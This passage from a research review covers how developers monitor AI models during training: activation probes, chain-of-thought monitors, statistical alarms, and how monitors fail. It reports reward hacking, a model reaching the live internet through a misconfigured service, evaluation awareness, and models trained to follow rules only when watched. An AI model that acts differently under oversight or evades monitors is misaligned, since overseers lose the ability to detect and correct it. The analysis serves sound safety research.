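These changes make alarm counts harder to interpret during training. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of tasks throughout a run, and the monitor raises no false alarms. If the model's reasoning becomes clearer and the monitor's true positive rate rises from 40% to 60%, the share of flagged outputs rises from 4% to 6%. Cheating would appear to have increased by 50%, though its actual rate was constant. If the reasoning became less informative, a real increase in cheating could go unnoticed. Developers therefore need to measure monitorability at the same checkpoints where they count alarms.

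The reward-hacking checkpoints from Golechha and colleagues provide a small test of whether such training damages the signal. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* tested them on a coding task in which subtle influences could lead the model to switch software libraries. The monitor detected 88% to 94% of the switches throughout training in GPT-OSS, and 75% in OLMo both before training and at step 20. The paper calls these results illustrative because the checkpoints were few, the samples were small, and reward hacking may have little to do with this kind of influence.

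### Monitoring of OpenAI's training runs

OpenAI has described how it monitors its own reinforcement-learning runs. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

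According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines call for live monitoring that misses few incidents (high recall) and for alerts that can pause a run automatically. Developers should also set limits beyond which a run can't proceed, and track whether models recognise tests. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because otherwise training could reward reasoning that looks good to the grader, and the model could learn to leave out what a monitor needs to see.

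Accounts differ on whether OpenAI monitors internal activations during frontier reinforcement learning. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) described classifiers that read activations at every sampled token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. This monitoring was required for reinforcement learning with tools on the most capable models, and the whole system added about 20% to the inference compute it monitored. In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described layered monitoring that starts with activation probes, followed by a reviewing model and an investigating agent. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that frontier reinforcement-learning runs skip the probes and start with the reviewing model because of the probes' sensitivity.

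In this system, the probes save compute by selecting which activity gets a closer look, but any such filter can miss something. Sending everything to the reviewing model takes more compute but removes that risk, so skipping the probes doesn't mean that they failed. Without them, the regular monitoring of these runs, as described in October, relies on reasoning and actions rather than activations.

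The system has caught at least one incident during training. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September, a model used a misconfigured network service to reach the live internet. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes after it happened, and a human responder began to review the alert three minutes later.

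OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment. Work on internal signals may follow. In November, OpenAI signed an agreement for Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, to assess OpenAI's models. The commentator thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the main objective is to monitor and debug training runs.

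## How can a real shift be told from noise or harmless change?

A monitor's reading can change between two checkpoints even if the model has not become more dangerous. Sampled answers differ from one attempt to the next, two training runs on the same data produce somewhat different weights, and harmless training also moves the activations. In October 2026, Kaplan found that even an unmodified model could seem to get worse. The model gave aligned answers 2.8 percentage points less often on one server than on another, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.6 points.

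### Controls

Developers can estimate how much a reading varies by chance with a null test, which compares two readings of the same model. The true difference is zero, so any difference they measure is noise. For a behavioural evaluation, they sample a second set of answers. The test is less informative for activations, because the same weights produce almost the same activations on the same prompts. Kaplan read Nghiem and colleagues' trait directions on three machines, and the readings agreed to within 0.03% of the typical activation length. When he repeated the fine-tuning with another random seed, some readings differed by more than 1.4% of that length. A developer who estimated the noise by rereading one checkpoint could therefore underestimate it by a factor of about 50.

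Telling harmful change from harmless change requires a second training run on benign data. This run should match the harmful one in its questions, number of examples and settings, so that only the content of the answers differs. Nghiem and colleagues used such a pair, with reckless sports stories in one dataset and safety-conscious ones in the other. The data should also match in superficial features such as length, which explained most of the rapid realignment that Rao and colleagues first observed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that fine-tuning can merely make a model less capable, which is hard to distinguish from misalignment, and that measured misalignment rates depend on the judge and its scoring threshold.

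Developers can also train several runs on datasets of the same size, replacing a different share of the correct answers with harmful ones in each run. This shows how much harmful data it takes to change the monitor's reading. A reading that rises with the share of harmful answers is harder to explain by chance than a difference between two runs.

A report of "no change" means little unless it comes with the smallest change the test could have found. Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as the change that a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time:

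minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the measured difference. The 1.96 keeps false detections at 5%, and the 0.84 raises the chance of a true detection from about half to 80%. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions.

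### Kaplan's experiment

Kaplan used LoRA to fine-tune two open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. Each training set contained 6,000 medical questions. The share of harmful answers ranged from 0 to 100%, and each set included all the harmful answers from the sets with smaller shares. Drift is the difference in the rate of aligned answers between a model trained on some harmful advice and the same model trained only on correct advice.

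The tests covered three dispositions. Thirty questions tested whether the model would turn down resources or influence that its task didn't need, and another thirty tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these questions had six paraphrases, which made 180 prompts for each of the first two dispositions. The third test used 35 harmful requests. A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, classified the replies.

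Every version answered every prompt twice. Kaplan compared versions prompt by prompt, so that differences in question difficulty cancelled out. He calculated the intervals by resampling whole questions, because paraphrases of one question tend to get similar answers. In one comparison this similarity tripled the variance, so the 180 prompts gave only as much information as 60 independent ones. Many studies of emergent misalignment use just eight questions. When Schreiber and Goldstein put the original eight to GPT-4o, the gap between the versions trained on secure and insecure code ranged from 2.1 points on one question to 32.1 on another, so a different choice of eight could have given a very different average.

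In the null tests, two samples from the same version typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest, and the 95% interval excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, the number expected by chance. Classifying the same 600 replies again gave the same label 98.5% of the time. The models' own randomness caused 73 to 96% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons, and the classifier caused 2 to 16%. Asking more questions would therefore improve precision far more than using a better classifier.

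The smallest drift the test could detect depended on the model. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest prompts, and the smallest detectable drift was about 3 points. Qwen without reasoning and Llama answered less consistently, and the smallest detectable drifts were between 6.5 and 11 points. Detecting a 5-point drift on these models would take 50 to 140 questions instead of 30. With the harmful requests, the smallest detectable drifts were 11 to 23 points.

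An overall score can miss a shift that affects only some dispositions. In a preliminary run on seven dispositions, fully harmful training lowered Qwen's overall rate of aligned answers by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the rate on self-interest fell by about 18 points. Kaplan then wrote new self-interest questions for the main study, because an effect chosen for being large in a small sample is often partly luck. The drop on the new questions was 12 points.

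### Drift with and without reasoning

The table shows how self-interest answers and the internal power-seeking reading changed with the dose. The internal reading is expressed as a percentage of the shift that fully harmful training caused.

| Harmful share | Qwen's answers, reasoning on (points) | Qwen's answers, reasoning off (points) | Qwen's internal reading | Llama's answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
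| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers hardly changed until 90% of the training data was harmful. For the 75% dose, Kaplan calculated how much drift the test could have missed. The 90% interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9 points, so the equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the interval, is ±2.9 points. With reasoning off, the same weights gave aligned answers 30 points less often than the benign version. On medical questions held out of training, switching reasoning off raised the share of harmful answers from 2% to 42%.

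A little reasoning was enough to produce most of this effect. In a separate experiment with the 75% dose, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift from 20.9 to 4.7 points. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots or a repeated sentence reduced it from 22.9 to about 15, although this result is less certain. Only 6 of 349 replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer, so the model did not seem to be reasoning its way to harmful positions and then hiding them. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed the model's direct answers, and that reasoning may let its original safety training take effect again. Reasoning also pushed every version towards 100% aligned answers, which left less room for differences, but this can't account for a gap of 30 points.

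The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 75% version without reasoning drifted by 30.4, 20.9 and 22.9 points in three separate experiments, a wider spread than we would expect from the null tests. The exact dose at which the answers changed with reasoning on is also uncertain, because Kaplan trained only one model at each of the 90, 95 and 99% doses.

### Which reading is right?

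Kaplan took the internal readings at the end of the prompt, with reasoning switched off. The readings describe the state from which the model answers directly, so their agreement with its direct answers isn't surprising. They can't show what the model would say after reasoning, and the experiment doesn't establish that they revealed a true disposition that the answers hid. For a product that always reasons, the answers with reasoning on are the better guide to behaviour, but those answers would be misleading for a product whose operators can shorten or disable reasoning to save money.

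The internal reading also matches the direct answers less closely than it appears from the curves. At the 50% dose, the reading had made 49% of its full shift but the direct answers only 35%. At the 25% dose, the reading had made 20% of its full shift, while two seeds at the 100% dose differed by 16%. Anything that grows with the share of harmful answers, including the influence of their style, would produce a rising curve.

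Training on correct medical advice moved Qwen's power-seeking reading about twice as far as the switch to harmful content did, but did not make its self-interest answers less aligned. If both shifts were in the same direction, about two-thirds of the total shift after fully harmful training came from a change that did not worsen those answers. Without the benign version for comparison, a developer could easily have mistaken that change for a dangerous one.

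Without reasoning, even the version of Qwen trained on correct advice had a refusal rate on harmful requests 31 points lower than the unmodified model's. Kaplan had not planned this comparison, but it shows that benign training data doesn't guarantee a safe result.

Testing with reasoning both on and off still doesn't cover other contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common countermeasures can leave misalignment that appears only with particular triggers. After one such countermeasure, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time when the prompt repeated an instruction from its training. A test without that instruction could have missed most of this misalignment.

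### False alarms when danger is rare

Even a monitor with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms. If a share p of checkpoints is dangerous, and the monitor flags a share d of dangerous checkpoints and a share f of safe ones, then

share of alarms that are correct = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

The monitor that Nghiem and colleagues tested caught 98.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of safe ones. The table applies these rates to 10,000 checkpoints.

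| Dangerous checkpoints | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,600 (46%) | 4,517 | 108 | 98% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 982 | 180 | 85% |
| 100 (1%) | 98 | 198 | 33% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 10 | 200 | 5% |

In Nghiem and colleagues' test, 46% of the checkpoints were dangerous because the team deliberately trained on harmful data. A company that fine-tunes on ordinary data would expect far fewer. If only 1% were dangerous, two out of three alarms would be false, even if the monitor worked just as well.

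The 33% is uncertain because the 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from 0.4 to 4.4%. At a 1% base rate, that means between 18 and 71% of alarms would be correct. The false positive rate could also be higher in a company's own runs, because the harmless runs in the test barely changed the activations.

Taking more readings produces more false alarms. Over 500 safe checkpoints, a false-alarm rate of 2.0% gives ten false alarms on average. If the readings were independent, a run of 500 with no false alarms would be almost impossible. But neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so false alarms will probably come in clusters. If each false alarm has an 80% chance of recurring at the next checkpoint, a cluster lasts five checkpoints on average, and the ten false alarms form about two clusters.

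When false alarms cluster, they cause fewer interruptions, but a second alarm does little to confirm the first. If readings were independent, two given neighbouring checkpoints would both raise false alarms 0.04% of the time. If a false alarm has an 80% chance of recurring at the next checkpoint, both would do so 1.6% of the time, hardly less than the 2.0% rate for a single false alarm. A behavioural evaluation, or a reading from a different kind of signal, would be a better check than another reading ten steps later.

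### A cumulative-sum alarm

An alarm that looks at each reading separately can miss a small shift that persists. The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence over time. It dates from 1954, and *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses it to find the point where a model's reasoning becomes confident. The version for an upward shift, as in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), is

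S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ₀ − δ), with S₀ = 0

Here x_t is the new reading, μ₀ is the normal average, and δ is an allowance for small fluctuations. The alarm sounds when S_t reaches a threshold h. Normal readings pull the sum back to zero, and the max keeps it from going negative, so a long run of normal readings doesn't delay detection of a later shift.

Suppose readings normally average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the allowance is 0.5, and the average rises to about 1 from the sixth reading onwards.

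| Reading number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 |

Every reading is below 2, so an alarm set at two standard deviations would not go off. The cumulative sum raises an alarm at reading 8 with h = 2 and at reading 12 with h = 4. The sum was last at zero at reading 5, which suggests that the shift began just after that. The developer can use this to choose which saved checkpoint to return to.

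A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The next table gives approximate averages for independent, normally distributed readings and a shift of one standard deviation.

| Threshold h | Readings between false alarms | Readings needed to detect the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 335 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 930 | 10.3 |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 makes false alarms nearly three times rarer and delays detection by only two more readings. *Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection* (2026) cites a proof that, when false alarms are rare, essentially no other rule has a shorter worst-case delay at the same false-alarm rate.

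Readings from training checkpoints violate the assumptions behind these numbers in two ways. First, neighbouring readings can be correlated. If the correlation is 0.8, the sum of many readings has nine times the variance it would have if they were independent, which makes false alarms much more frequent. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with an alarm score that depends on its own past, and concludes that the false-alarm rate must be measured. Second, harmless training moves the readings steadily away from their starting values, so a fixed μ₀ would eventually trigger an alarm in almost every run. Developers could instead set μ₀ at each training step to the average reading from matched benign runs at that step, and use the spread across those runs' random seeds as the standard deviation.

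The delay also depends on how often the monitor takes readings. In a 120-step fine-tuning run with a reading every ten steps, a delay of eight readings would last two-thirds of the run.

### What a null result allows

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers in 300 independent trials. If its true rate of harmful answers is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)^300, which is 4.9% at r = 1%. The result therefore rules out only rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. More generally, zero harmful answers in n independent trials rule out only rates above about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials with no harmful answers.

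The trials are rarely independent. If the 300 answers came from paraphrases of a few dozen questions, and their similarity tripled the variance as in Kaplan's worst case, they would count as only about 100 independent answers, and the limit would rise to about 3%.

Judges also miss some harmful answers. In one of Kaplan's experiments, the unmodified Qwen had 100 harmful medical exchanges in its prompt, and the classifier flagged none of its 194 answers to medical questions as harmful. That result is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.5%, or about 2% after allowing for the classifier having recognised only 77% of known harmful answers. It doesn't cover another 46 questions, which the model left unanswered because it ran out of tokens while reasoning.

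Comparing two low rates takes even more data. According to Kaplan, a study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each model to distinguish a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% with 80% power.

### What a timely alarm could save

The case for a timely alarm depends on Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that models learned about 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared, an average over only seven runs. The table gives each run's last safe step, out of 40, and the share of the task the model had learned by then. A dash marks a run that did not produce significant misalignment.

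| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | step 8, 93.3% learned | step 8, 100% learned |
| Qwen3-235B | step 24, 96.6% learned | step 12, 75.1% learned |
| Llama-3.1-70B | – | step 28, 87.2% learned |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | – | step 36, 98.5% learned |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | – | step 32, 100% learned |

The 95% interval for the average is roughly 85 to 100%. Even that range assumes the runs are independent, although they come from only five models. The last safe step varied from 8 to 36 and differed between two seeds of the same model, so a developer couldn't choose a fixed stopping point in advance.

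"Safe" in this table means only that the difference from the version trained on secure code was not statistically significant. At the final checkpoint, one Llama-3.1-70B run scored 0.99 points worse than its secure counterpart on a ten-point alignment scale and did not count as misaligned (p = 0.051), while a Qwen3-235B run that scored 1.02 points worse did count because its scores were less noisy. An equivalence bound at each checkpoint would show how much misalignment could have gone undetected. Schreiber and Goldstein also searched backwards from the end of training and took the first checkpoint without a significant difference as the end of the safe period, so a nonsignificant result that occurred by chance late in a run could make that period look longer than it was.

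How much of a task a model learns before becoming misaligned depends on the training data. When the same team trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, on average after only 38.6% of the improvement in training loss. None could reach 90% of the improvement without becoming misaligned. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice and found none that gave clearly better alignment at a similar or lower loss. Apparent differences between schedules shrank as they evaluated more answers. With data like these, developers would have to choose between teaching the model the full task and keeping it aligned, even if they had a perfectly timed alarm.

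A monitor also has to be compared with simpler precautions. Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't access GPT-4o's intermediate checkpoints, so they fine-tuned it at 3% of the default learning rate. Without any monitoring, the resulting model kept 97.7% of the task performance and showed 76.5% less misalignment.

Stopping early may also leave some of the misalignment in place. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the early-stopped models system prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to the version trained on secure code (36%) than to the fully trained one (74%). The early-stopped Qwen3-235B reached 43 to 48% under several such prompts, close to the fully trained version's 52 to 53% and about twice the rate of the version trained on secure code.

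## Would these signals remain reliable in more capable models?

The trait monitor has the most detailed error rates of any signal described so far, but they come from supervised fine-tuning of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Nghiem and colleagues leave open whether its readings would follow the same pattern under reinforcement learning, and they don't claim that it would catch hidden backdoors or a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Frontier training lasts longer, relies heavily on reinforcement learning, and produces models more likely to recognise tests. A monitor that worked on the small models could therefore give reassuring readings for a dangerous frontier model.

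### Directions that rotate

If a trait's direction rotates during training, a direction extracted beforehand records only part of the change. Suppose training moves the activations a distance m along the model's current power-seeking direction, which has rotated by an angle θ from the original one. The fixed direction then records

reading = m · cos θ

| Rotation | Share of the displacement recorded | Reading for a displacement of 10 |
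|---|---|---|
| 17° | 96% | 9.6 |
| 35° | 82% | 8.2 |
| 60° | 50% | 5.0 |
| 90° | 0% | 0 |

With an alarm threshold of 6, the same change in the model would raise an alarm after a 35° rotation but not after a 60° rotation.

Rotation harms a probe less when the probe only has to classify inputs. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained linear probes to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models derived from its base model: the developer's chat version and a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning written by its R1 model. The direction from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the benchmark that supplied the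 training prompts and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from other sources. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in accuracy.

However, AUROC measures only the ranking of inputs, so it doesn't change when every score falls by the same amount, which is the kind of change a drift monitor is meant to measure. When the trait monitor moved from LoRA to full fine-tuning, its AUROC stayed at 0.92 to 0.93, but its fixed threshold missed more than a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints.

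In other tests, even the ranking got worse. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, applied probes for four safety-related properties to updated versions of a 2-billion and a 7-billion-parameter model. After LoRA fine-tuning, the AUROC dropped by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54% of cases, depending on the variant, compared with 1 to 3% after quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision. Across all updates, drops this large occurred in 57% of cases for probes for personal information and in 8% for probes that separate requests a model should refuse from safe ones. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes on models still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 steps.

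The evidence conflicts on how much reinforcement learning changes a model's internals. Tsatsos tried some reinforcement-learning checkpoints but left them out of the study because their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained by GRPO. The direction that separates reasoning problems from factual questions had an average cosine of 0.453 between the two models, a rotation of about 63°. Nabi didn't train the GRPO version, so part of the rotation could have another cause if that version started from a different checkpoint. Neither result is strong evidence about a frontier run, where reinforcement learning may continue for far longer.

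Besides rotating, a direction can fail as a signal when the training method changes. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code and compared its activation drift with a misaligned-persona direction. With LoRA the two aligned, but the alignment weakened as the adapter's rank increased, and with full fine-tuning its sign reversed. A monitor based on this direction could therefore have shown full fine-tuning moving the model away from misalignment, even though some fully fine-tuned models of that size in the same work gave misaligned answers about a fifth of the time. In the smaller models that Nghiem and colleagues studied, by contrast, both methods moved the activations in nearly the same direction.

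### Refitting and realignment

Developers can respond to rotation by extracting the directions again at each checkpoint. Nabi's freshly trained probe had an AUROC of 1.00 before and after reinforcement learning, so the distinction was still readable. But the task was easy, since a classifier using only word frequencies reached 0.991.

Alternatively, developers can keep the old probe and translate the new activations for it. They run the same texts through both checkpoints and fit a matrix A and an offset b that minimize

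Σ_x ‖A·h_k(x) + b − h₀(x)‖²

Here h₀(x) and h_k(x) are the activations on text x before training and at step k. The texts need no labels. Dingeto found that this method restored the probes' performance in all nine cases tested, while a rotation alone recovered about half of the loss. Duan's label-free realignment repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Both results suggest that training had moved the information rather than erased it.

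Realignment works well for a probe that sorts inputs, but it can erase the drift that developers want to measure. The best offset b makes the average translated activation equal the average original activation. If developers fit the translation on the reference prompts and then read the seven traits on those same prompts, every measured change will be exactly zero, however much the model has changed. Fitting on other texts helps only partly, because the translation still removes any shift that both sets of texts share, and a broad change in disposition might be such a shift.

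Refitting carries a similar risk because the definition of the trait changes along with the model. If training teaches a model to treat gathering influence as part of being helpful, the refitted helpfulness direction would include this, and the reading could show no loss of helpfulness. Scaling each direction to unit length also hides whether the model still distinguishes the two sides of the trait as strongly as before.

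Developers could report the fixed reading, the refitted reading, the angle between the directions, and the length of the new direction before scaling. They could also fit the translation on a matched benign run and apply it to the monitored run. If the two runs rotate in similar ways, this would preserve differences caused by the data. Another option is to limit the rotation itself. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a training method that keeps activations closer to those of the base model. The method was designed to preserve what the model learned in pre-training, so its effect on monitors would need separate tests.

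Researchers could test which approach works by splitting a long reinforcement-learning run in two, adding a known source of misalignment to one branch, and applying the fixed, refitted and realigned readings to both. A usable reading would rise only in the altered branch.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness makes behavioural evaluations less trustworthy, and researchers use those evaluations to label the checkpoints on which they calibrate monitors. If a dangerous checkpoint behaves well because it recognises a test, researchers may label it safe and calibrate the monitor on the wrong label.

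Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs that models recognize when they are being tested. They studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, and extracted a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. At the best layer, this direction separated ordinary chats from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. They also used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the models' answers showed any awareness of being tested. The table gives the share of answers that showed it at successive stages of training for two Olmo 3 models, based on 3,000 answers per version.

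| Stage | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Training on preferred answers | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Reasoning version | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Most of these answers contained only weak or ambiguous hints. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that such counts are lower bounds, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it does.

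The internal direction rotated by 44° in the smaller model and 34° in the larger one during supervised fine-tuning, then hardly moved. But it didn't predict which answers would mention a test. Across all models and layers, its correlation with the judge's scores stayed below 0.19, about what random directions achieved. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports similar difficulty with a model built to signal its awareness by emitting a marker. The best of ten probes predicted the marker with a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks, and the probes built from contrasting prompts had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. Developers can't yet rely on such probes to discard evaluations that a model has recognised.

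Larger models may be harder to test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts better as model size increased. This doesn't prove that larger models reason about being tested, since they may just represent differences in wording more clearly. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found in 11 models that the depth at which the distinction between test and deployment prompts appears depends on model size, so a layer chosen on a small model may be the wrong one in a large model.

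It is less clear how much awareness changes behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This difference may arise because suspicion is more common in obviously dangerous scenarios, where a model would be more careful anyway, and *SayDo* found no systematic influence on outcomes. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites stronger evidence from an Anthropic experiment, in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness by altering its activations and in some cases made the model more likely to take misaligned actions. Heidari and colleagues also cite a 2026 Anthropic document about a third-party evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because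 the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

### Dispositions that depend on the situation

Nghiem and colleagues read activations on neutral prompts partly to make the monitor less sensitive to such behaviour. A polite answer can't hide a change in the activations, because the monitor reads them before the model writes anything. Readings can shift even when answers stay the same, as they did in Kaplan's reasoning model.

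However, a neutral prompt may never activate the disposition that matters. Suppose a model learns to behave badly in one kind of situation, and that this shifts its activations by half their usual length only in that situation. If one of the 115 reference prompts evokes the situation, the average activation moves by 0.5/115, or about 0.004 times its usual length. Harmless sports stories moved Llama's average by 0.41, almost a hundred times as far. If none of the prompts evokes the situation, the average doesn't change.

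Reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's disposition to behave differently when monitored. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Kimi K2.6 a set of traits that ordinary training could plausibly produce. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to do its tasks well and follow company rules that conflicted with helping users. Across three environments, the gap between how often it followed the rules when monitored and when unmonitored grew from 1 to 18 percentage points before reinforcement learning to 43 to 95 points afterwards.

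The reward neither favoured nor penalised this behaviour. Every training episode was monitored, so a model that followed the rules only when watched would have earned the same score as one that always followed them. The researchers decided when to stop training by measuring only the rewarded behaviour, as a production run might, and that measurement contained no information about the gap between monitored and unmonitored behaviour. In two of the three environments, the gap depended on the implanted traits, since a control model without them showed no gap after the same reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that training can amplify the disposition once it exists, but it doesn't measure how often the disposition arises naturally.

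A defender of neutral prompts could reply that training often leaves general traces. Narrow fine-tuning shifts activations even on unrelated text, although mixing in varied data weakened that trace in tests by Minder and colleagues. A more direct approach is to add pairs of reference prompts that present the same task with and without signs of oversight, and record

c(k) = average over tasks of [h_k(task, unobserved) − h_k(task, observed)]

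A change in c(k) would show that the model has begun to represent the two situations differently, but not that it acts differently, because learning more about how monitoring works could cause the same change. Developers would still have to compare the model's behaviour in the two situations, and the pairs only cover situations that someone thought to include.

The checkpoints from Mitrani Hadida and colleagues would suit a direct test. Researchers could fix a monitor's prompts and threshold in advance, then see whether neutral or paired prompts revealed the growing gap without also raising alarms on the control model.

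### Selection and training pressure

A monitor can also become less reliable because of how developers use it. Suppose each checkpoint has a true level of danger, and the monitor's reading equals that level plus an error. The level and the error vary independently, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the average result when a team keeps the checkpoint with the lowest reading.

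| Checkpoints compared | Reading of the one chosen | Its true level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −1.6 | −0.8 |
| 20 | −2.6 | −1.3 |
| 100 | −3.5 | −1.8 |

Choosing checkpoints this way finds safer ones, but only half of the apparent improvement is real. The other half comes from picking checkpoints whose errors happen to make them look safer, and this exaggeration grows with the number of candidates.

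Retrying after an alarm becomes dangerous when no candidate run is safe. Suppose every run on some dataset makes the model misaligned, and the monitor has an independent 1.8% chance of missing each one. A team that changes the settings and tries again after each alarm has about an even chance of getting a run that raises no alarm within 38 attempts. That run would be as dangerous as the rest. This can happen without anyone intending it, because adjusting the data until the alarms stop has the same effect.

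Training a model directly on a monitor's output puts far more optimization pressure on the monitor than using it to choose among a few checkpoints. Training against internal monitors has weakened them in experiments, including those in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026).

Developers can limit the problem by using a signal only to prompt human investigation, keeping it out of the reward and any automatic choice of checkpoint. This removes the direct pressure toward clean readings, but some selection for them returns whenever people change the run in response to an alarm. A clean reading is therefore weaker evidence when it follows many such restarts and changes than when it comes on the first attempt.

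A second precaution is to reserve some signals for validation. In the example with 20 checkpoints, a reserved monitor whose errors are unrelated to the first monitor's would average −1.3 for the chosen checkpoint, which is the correct value. If its errors had a correlation of 0.8 with the first monitor's, it would average about −2.4 and repeat most of the exaggeration. Seven directions from paraphrased prompts would probably make a poor reserve, because they measure the same activations in much the same way. A behavioural evaluation in a different setting would be more independent. Even a good reserve becomes less useful as a check if developers consult it often and change the model each time.

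A developer who uses a monitor only for alerts, and never trains on it, gives up one way of correcting the model. Researchers could measure the trade-off by randomly assigning similar training runs to three groups: one that ignores the monitor, one that uses it for alerts, and one that uses it to choose checkpoints. They could then compare the monitor's error rates across the groups by checking it against a thorough behavioural evaluation that played no part in those decisions.

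### The shortage of labelled failures

All of these tests require researchers to know which checkpoints are dangerous, and they rarely know this for the most serious failures. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something.

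They compare two kinds of deception. An opossum that plays dead misleads a predator by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. A model trained to misbehave after a trigger phrase may be more like the opossum. If the two kinds of deception work differently inside a model, a detector that performs perfectly on models trained this way could miss deception that a model plans.

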